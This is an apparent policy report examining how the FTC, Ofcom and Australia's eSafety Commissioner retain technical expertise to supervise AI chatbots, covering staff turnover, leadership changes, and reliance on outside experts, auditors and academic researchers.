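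The FTC's reversal of the Rytr settlement was a change of policy that the new leadership was entitled to make. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that FTC rules allow the agency to reopen a final order when the public interest or changed circumstances warrant it, and that Rytr consented. The agency had not forgotten why it brought the case, since Andrew Ferguson had taken part in the original decision. The complaint, his dissent, the settlement and the reasons for reversing it are all on record, so a future Commission could draw on them if it wanted to revive the case.

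The reversal matters more for its implications for other settlements. The AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders, and Rytr's was the first that it set aside as a result. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* traces the review to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025. Rytr's settlement lasted about one year instead of the usual 20. While a settlement is in force, staff have a reason to follow a company's product and keep notes on how it changes. That work ends with the settlement, and nobody can later record what a chatbot was saying in the years it went unmonitored.

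The five-seat Commission had only two members when it reversed the Rytr decision, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and a third Republican who was still voting in September had left by late December. So small a Commission, drawn from one party, is less likely to produce written dissents. That matters for institutional memory because Ferguson's 2024 dissent preserved the argument that the agency later adopted. If nobody dissents from today's decisions, a later Commission will have to work out the opposing case from scratch.

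Technologists probably hold more of the knowledge needed to supervise chatbots than commissioners do. The FTC's staffing totals do not show how many of the Office of Technology's engineers remain, but the agency has very likely lost some knowledge, because experts with good prospects elsewhere tend to leave shrinking agencies. The removed posts are not evidence of this, since an agency can delete an article while its author still works there. The report on companion chatbots, expected in 2027, will be a better guide. If it compares the companies' testing methods in detail, the agency must still have people who understand them.

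### Ofcom's turnover, new leaders and review

Ofcom's staff turnover was 7.6% in 2025/26, lower than in previous years, and it filled 42% of its vacancies from within. The turnover figure excludes people who change jobs inside Ofcom, so it would not count a chatbot supervisor who moved to telecoms, although former colleagues could still consult them.

Even a low rate is a risk for a small team. Suppose five engineers look after Ofcom's chatbot tests, and each has a 7.6% chance of leaving in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one leaves within a year is:

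1 − 0.924⁵ ≈ 33%

If engineers leave at twice the average rate, the chance that at least one of the five will leave within a year is about 56%. The risk of losing knowledge depends on how many of them can do each job. At the average rate, if only one engineer knows how to run a particular test, there is about a 21% chance that Ofcom will lose that knowledge within three years. If two know, the chance that both will have left is about 4.5%. Training a second person takes much less work than rebuilding a test.

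Ofcom says it faces a difficult, competitive market for skills including cyber security, technology, data and AI. It also uses temporary specialists. On 31 March 2026 it had 14 highly paid off-payroll contractors, a small number in an organisation of almost 1,700, and 10 of them had been there for less than a year. Ofcom doesn't reveal how many of the 14 worked on online safety. It says it tries to recruit permanent staff when it expects to need a skill for longer.

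Ofcom's online safety group changed leaders twice in the run-up to the Act's illegal content duties. Gillian Whitehead left as director on 31 December 2024, and Lindsey Fussell, who filled in, left on 14 March 2025. Oliver Griffiths joined from outside Ofcom three days later, the day the duties took effect. He has now been in the post for more than 20 months, including the whole of the Grok case. An outside review of Ofcom's board in February 2026 found that it covered executive succession well, but a board can more easily overlook the need to keep a second engineer who can rerun a test.

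Sir Ian Cheshire became chair of Ofcom in June 2026 for a four-year term, according to GRIP's *Sir Ian Cheshire announced as preferred candidate to chair Ofcom*. His predecessor, Lord Grade, had been due to finish at the end of April. Because the chair works up to three days a week and Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive since 2020, runs Ofcom from day to day, the new chair is more likely to change Ofcom's priorities than its technical knowledge.

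In a letter to ministers on 15 July, Cheshire (2026) described a wide-ranging review of Ofcom's online safety work. The review covers how Ofcom organises this work, how it should divide its effort between writing policy, checking compliance and enforcing the law, and whether it has the right people and skills to work quickly. The technology secretary had already told Ofcom, in a letter from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT's *June progress statement*), that she looked forward to his assessment of what should change in its structures.

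The review could help or harm institutional memory. Cheshire wrote that his top priority was to learn from the first years of the Act, and a review is a good time to write down lessons while the people who learned them are still at Ofcom. But none of the six subjects he listed for the review was how Ofcom keeps records or passes on expertise. A faster organisation may also spend less time on handover notes. If Ofcom regroups its staff by type of harm, the person who knows Snapchat's history may end up working on fraud across 20 services.

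Cheshire told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October that Ofcom was "literally just finishing" the review, and that he wanted to discuss it with the Secretary of State before giving the MPs more detail. Ofcom does not appear to have published the outcome. The ministers responsible may also have changed, since Cheshire wrote his July letter to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by December the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was running the consultation on chatbots.

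Ofcom's leadership changes have not visibly interrupted its work on AI. Its researchers continued the chatbot tests they had announced in June, and the investigation into X carried on. There is no public evidence that Ofcom has lost technical knowledge, though it would rarely announce such a loss. In June, the technology secretary asked Ofcom to give Parliament regular public updates on its enforcement strategy and outcomes. These could provide a check, and if they record why Ofcom closed a case or accepted a company's promise, future staff and outsiders will be able to refer to those reasons.

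### eSafety's change of commissioner

eSafety depends on one person more than the other regulators do, because Australian law gives its powers to a single office holder. Julie Inman Grant has been that person since 2017. In January 2022 the government reappointed her for five years, as Fletcher (2022), in *eSafety Commissioner Reappointed*, announced. Her term ends on 15 January 2027, according to *eSafety Commissioner*, an entry in the Australian government's official directory. No successor appears to have emerged publicly by early December, less than six weeks before that date.

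She has run the office for most of its existence and worked for large technology companies before that. Fletcher, then the communications minister, credited that experience with helping to make Australia a world leader in online safety. A successor can read the notices that eSafety sent to the companion chatbot companies, but will not inherit her contacts or her sense of which companies delay. Some of those relationships now have a formal basis in a cooperation group that Ofcom, the European Commission and eSafety set up in 2025. Senior officials have met twice.

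Most of eSafety's knowledge should survive Commissioner Inman Grant's departure, because the staff do not leave with her. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) must provide as many staff as the commissioner reasonably requires (ACMA, 2025). Court cases and legal notices also belong to the office, not to Inman Grant. ACMA's *Corporate plan 2026–27* (2026), which includes eSafety's plans, runs until 2029–30.

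The strain on those staff may be a bigger risk. After a staff survey, eSafety (2026) made managing priorities and workloads its only organisation-wide priority for the year. It also promised to manage change better and improve access to tools and resources. Staff who are short of time are likely to put off documenting their work, because nobody notices the gaps until someone leaves.

eSafety also fills some jobs with temporary staff. ACMA's *Temporary Employment Register* invites people to join a list from which managers can fill short-term posts. The register does not show how many temporary staff eSafety has or whether any of them test products, so it is weak evidence of dependence on outsiders. iTnews' *eSafety tech leadership reshuffle sees CIO elevated* reports that eSafety has also reorganised its technology leadership, and quotes a job advert about the need for "strong evidence handling".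 That would help a new commissioner to use old cases, provided the system stores test results as carefully as complaints.

McConvey (2026), in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, reports that Australia may replace its single commissioner with a committee to enforce a planned duty of care, which would make platforms responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. If the members' terms ended at different times, some of the committee's knowledge would remain whenever one of them left. But the FTC has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and three were empty by December 2025.

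## How far regulators can rely on outside experts

Regulators that cannot hire or keep enough technologists can use outside experts, but somebody inside the regulator still has to direct the work. The British government has an institute that tests AI models, Ofcom can appoint an expert and make the regulated company pay, and academics run experiments that no regulator has tried.

### The FTC's case for its own technologists

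In a March 2024 report on how law enforcement agencies can build technical capacity, FTC staff recommended that agencies employ their own technologists from several fields, including software engineering, data science, security and product design. Their model was the FTC's Office of Technology, which is separate from the bureaus that bring consumer protection and competition cases but lends its staff to both. A separate office lets a few specialists serve the whole agency and check each other's work, but a lawyer who does not notice the technical question in a case may never consult them.

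Lawyers need technical help throughout an investigation. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm. To find out why, the agency has to request the instructions and filter settings from that day before the company deletes them. When the files arrive, someone has to judge whether a gap in the logs is routine or suspicious. If the case ends in a 20-year settlement, a promise of "reasonable safeguards" will be hard to enforce unless an engineer has helped turn it into testable requirements.

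FTC staff had an interest in this conclusion, because their office was only a year old and they had to justify its existence. But eSafety's experience with companion chatbots supports it. The regulator asked four companies for an "error rate" that was the wrong measure, and an expert who joined after the replies arrived could not have corrected the question.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays its engineers far more than Ofcom's typical salary, probably understands the most advanced models better than any online safety regulator. According to Computer Weekly, AI minister Kanishka Narayan says the government works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before the systems are in wide use.

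The Institute can therefore reach companies that Ofcom mostly cannot. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, said in February 2026 that the Institute's work was very helpful because Ofcom does not "have powers into that upstream layer", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). He meant the developers who build models, rather than the services that offer them to the public. Ofcom supervises Snapchat, for example, but not OpenAI or Google as suppliers of the models behind Snapchat's My AI.

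The two bodies' published joint work is only partly about consumer chatbots. Ofcom says they worked with the National Cyber Security Centre in 2026 to brief industry on the cyber risks of advanced AI, after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The Institute's Challenge Fund has also paid for research closer to Ofcom's online safety work. It supported *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study of extremism risks in chatbots and AI companions by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. Ofcom could reuse the study's testing method, although the Online Safety Act does not cover most private conversations with companions.

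The Institute depends on developers' goodwill. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* stressed that the Institute "is not a regulator". The MPs warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models before release, learn about incidents, or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The government had earlier promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but the MPs still listed the lack of legal powers over access to models as one of ten gaps.

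Ofcom would struggle to build a case on developers' voluntary cooperation with the Institute. Developers may stop opening their systems if the results go to a body that can fine their customers. The Institute also focuses mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks, so it has less reason to study how a chatbot talks to a lonely 14-year-old. Even when it tests the right model, the app built on it can behave differently, as Wang and colleagues found.

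### Networks of regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the members pool their expertise, advise innovators and hold events. In 2025/26 the forum focused on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Its plans for 2026/27 include research on robotics and how consumers respond to AI, and work on specialist skills across the four regulators. None of the forum projects that Ofcom lists involves testing a chatbot.

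Direct contact between two members has been more useful for AI features. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO was working with Ofcom on Grok, and the two regulators share an office. Their powers complement each other, because the ICO can also investigate images that never leave a private chat. However, each collects evidence under its own law, and Ofcom can share confidential information about a business only for purposes the law allows.

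Cooperation also takes staff time on both sides. Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, wants to do more AI work with the ICO and other regulators. The Commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. The Commission is not a member of the forum but has worked with it on fairness in AI. Breeze thought four permanent members was about right for the forum, partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate.

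The Global Online Safety Regulators Network does similar work across borders. In 2026 it has focused on shared problems, including AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and Ofcom has joined its workshops on AI. In February the network issued a joint statement on age checks. Asked what he would do differently, Breeze said he would like more international coordination, because the companies that build the most advanced models are very large and operate in many countries.

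Regulators can agree on principles much more easily than they can investigate together, because they enforce different laws. eSafety and Ofcom were in touch about Grok within days, but each had to pursue its own case.

The network could share test prompts without sharing anything confidential. Experts would write the prompts once, and regulators would each run them from their own country and compare the results. This would save some of the most expensive work and show whether a company protects children better in one country than in another. Britain and Australia have a good basis for trying it, since their 2024 online safety agreement covers the harms of generative AI, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

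eSafety had less expertise to draw on at home. In May 2026 Australia was still establishing its own AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The memorandum commits the Australian and British institutes to sharing their knowledge of how to test AI systems, which should eventually help eSafety too.

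### Experts who examine one company

*Online Safety Act 2023, Section 104* (2023) lets Ofcom appoint a "skilled person" to report on a company, or make the company appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays the expert directly. This power, available since January 2024, suits difficult AI cases. Ofcom can use it to assess a possible breach, or to understand a company's risk of committing one and how to reduce it.

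In its February 2025 guidance, Ofcom lists a shortage of in-house specialist skills as one reason to appoint an expert. Ofcom sets the questions, usually asks to see a draft report, and may want regular progress updates. The expert must normally be independent of the company and able to keep the company's information confidential. Ofcom kept expert reports in the guidance when it updated it in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*.

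The company must help the expert, and so must its current and former staff and anyone who provides it with relevant services. On that wording, an expert examining My AI could ask OpenAI or Google for help, and an expert examining Grok could question engineers who have left. Section 104 could therefore give Ofcom some of the upstream access that Breeze said it lacks, but only in a case about a service that the Act covers.

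Ofcom does not appear to have announced a skilled person's report on any AI feature, though it could have commissioned one privately. It expects to reserve these reports for serious or complex cases. The investigation into X looks like such a case, because it may depend on whether Grok's safeguards were good enough. Other British regulators, including the FCA, already use skilled persons, as Bristows points out, so Ofcom would not have to create a process from scratch.

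Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO was gaining a similar power to require third-party technical reports at a company's expense. He expected it to help the ICO look "under the hood" at how companies build and test models. Two regulators examining the same chatbot could then commission overlapping reports unless they agree on the questions first.

The EU relies on auditors much more heavily. The Digital Services Act requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the company chooses the auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the law bars an audit firm from auditing a company to which it sold related services in the previous year, auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row, or accepting a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives a positive or negative opinion on the company's compliance. If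 the auditor recommends changes, the company must make them or explain why it will not.

These rules leave in place the main incentive for auditors to be lenient, since a firm that is hard on a company may lose the next year's contract. Many of the first auditors were large accounting firms, which know how to check whether a company followed a procedure but have less experience testing chatbots. The audits did not stop X from leaving Grok out of its published risk reports.

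Ofcom has more control over its experts than the European Commission has over auditors under the EU system, because Ofcom can choose the expert and write the questions, even though the company pays. It loses some of that control if it lets the company propose the expert. Ofcom allows companies to consider cost when proposing someone, and the cheapest acceptable candidate is unlikely to be the best one for a hard technical question.

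Ofcom also expects to work more with firms that sell independent checks of AI systems, and thinks they could help with audits against specific regulatory requirements. But the people who know most about testing image generators often work for AI companies or hope to sell to them, so Ofcom may find few independent experts.

### Research agencies and academics

Research agencies are useful for short projects that need many people or specialist experience, such as interviewing children. Ofcom, for example, has hired agencies to run fictional child accounts. A regulator can tell an agency exactly what to study, but much of what the agency's staff learn leaves with them when the contract ends.

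Academics choose their own subjects and publish their methods, so companies find it harder to dismiss their findings as a regulator's bias. Academics have also measured things regulators need to know, such as how a chatbot's behavior differs between its app and its API. But they cannot compel a company to hand over its logs.

Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (July 2025) reported that it had become harder for researchers to get data from online services. Companies had cut back the tools for collecting it, and researchers who copied it automatically from websites faced more legal risk. Ofcom described three options for the government. The third was an independent intermediary between researchers and companies, which could take three forms.

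| Option | How researchers would get data | What it would mean for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify existing law | They collect public data, or people donate their own | Conversations are private, so researchers would depend on donated ones |
| New duties on companies | Companies approve researchers and give them set types of data | Access could be quick, but researchers could not choose the data |
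| Direct access intermediary | An outside body approves researchers and helps to settle disputes; companies hold the data | Fairer access, but probably to the same limited data |
| Notice to service intermediary | Researchers request particular data through the outside body | They could ask for private data, such as a sample of conversations about self-harm |
| Repository intermediary | The outside body holds the data or runs a single portal to it | Comparing chatbots would be easier, but a central store of private chats would be a serious privacy risk |

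The notice to service model is the most promising for chatbots, because researchers could request the conversations relevant to a particular question. It would also be one of the hardest to run. Ofcom found it unclear whether any existing authority had the skills to act as an intermediary, so the scheme would need a body with those skills before it could bring in outside expertise.

In *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* (2024, updated 2025), Ofcom concluded that no single access model would meet every researcher's needs and suggested combining several. Ofcom also explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Parliament passed while Ofcom was working on the report, lets ministers set up an access scheme but does not oblige them to.

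Even with better access, academics could not replace supervisors. They study what interests them and what they can get funded, and their papers often appear after a company has replaced the model they tested. A regulator can use their methods right away, but it has to run the tests again on the current product.

### What regulators need to keep in-house

There is a good case for pooling specialists, because several British public bodies compete for the same few engineers and would otherwise each have to learn how the same models work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that many regulators lack technical AI expertise and that the most advanced systems may need a more centralised approach. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, compared AI to medicines, which have their own regulator.

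Breeze replied that AI might be more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments leave to the regulators of each industry. If ministers created a coordinating body, he wanted it to hand Ofcom the matters Ofcom knows best. He has a point about chatbots, because a central team could explain why a filter fails but would not know which of Snapchat's promises to check or what British law requires of the company.

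An outside expert can test a feature, but the regulator still has to define the test, question the results and make the legal decision. Suppose Ofcom had appointed an expert to examine Grok's image editing in January 2026. Ofcom would first have had to decide which dates to cover, since X changed the feature that month, and whether the expert should test the public account on X or the model behind it. If the expert then reported that the safeguards blocked 97% of harmful requests, Ofcom staff would have had to ask who wrote the requests, whether they resembled what users had typed, and how many images the other 3% represented. Lawyers would then have had to decide whether that failure rate broke the law, and defend the decision in court.

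Officials need technical knowledge even when the company does the testing. Ofcom can require a company to run a test while Ofcom officials watch, usually by screen sharing, but the officials cannot operate the system themselves. An official who does not understand the feature could watch a flawless test of a version that is not available to users, and would not know which setting to ask about.

Outside experts are therefore most useful for answering a difficult question about one product and for developing methods that several regulators can share. They are a poor substitute for staff who notice within a week that a feature has changed, because a regulator has to know about a problem before it can commission a report on it. This limit matters more to Ofcom than to the FTC, which works case by case.

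A regulator that uses outside experts can keep more of what they learn by requiring them to hand over their prompts, code, grading rules and full results with the report, and by assigning one of its own engineers to work alongside them. That engineer could then rerun the test after the company's next update, so the regulator wouldn't have to pay for another report.
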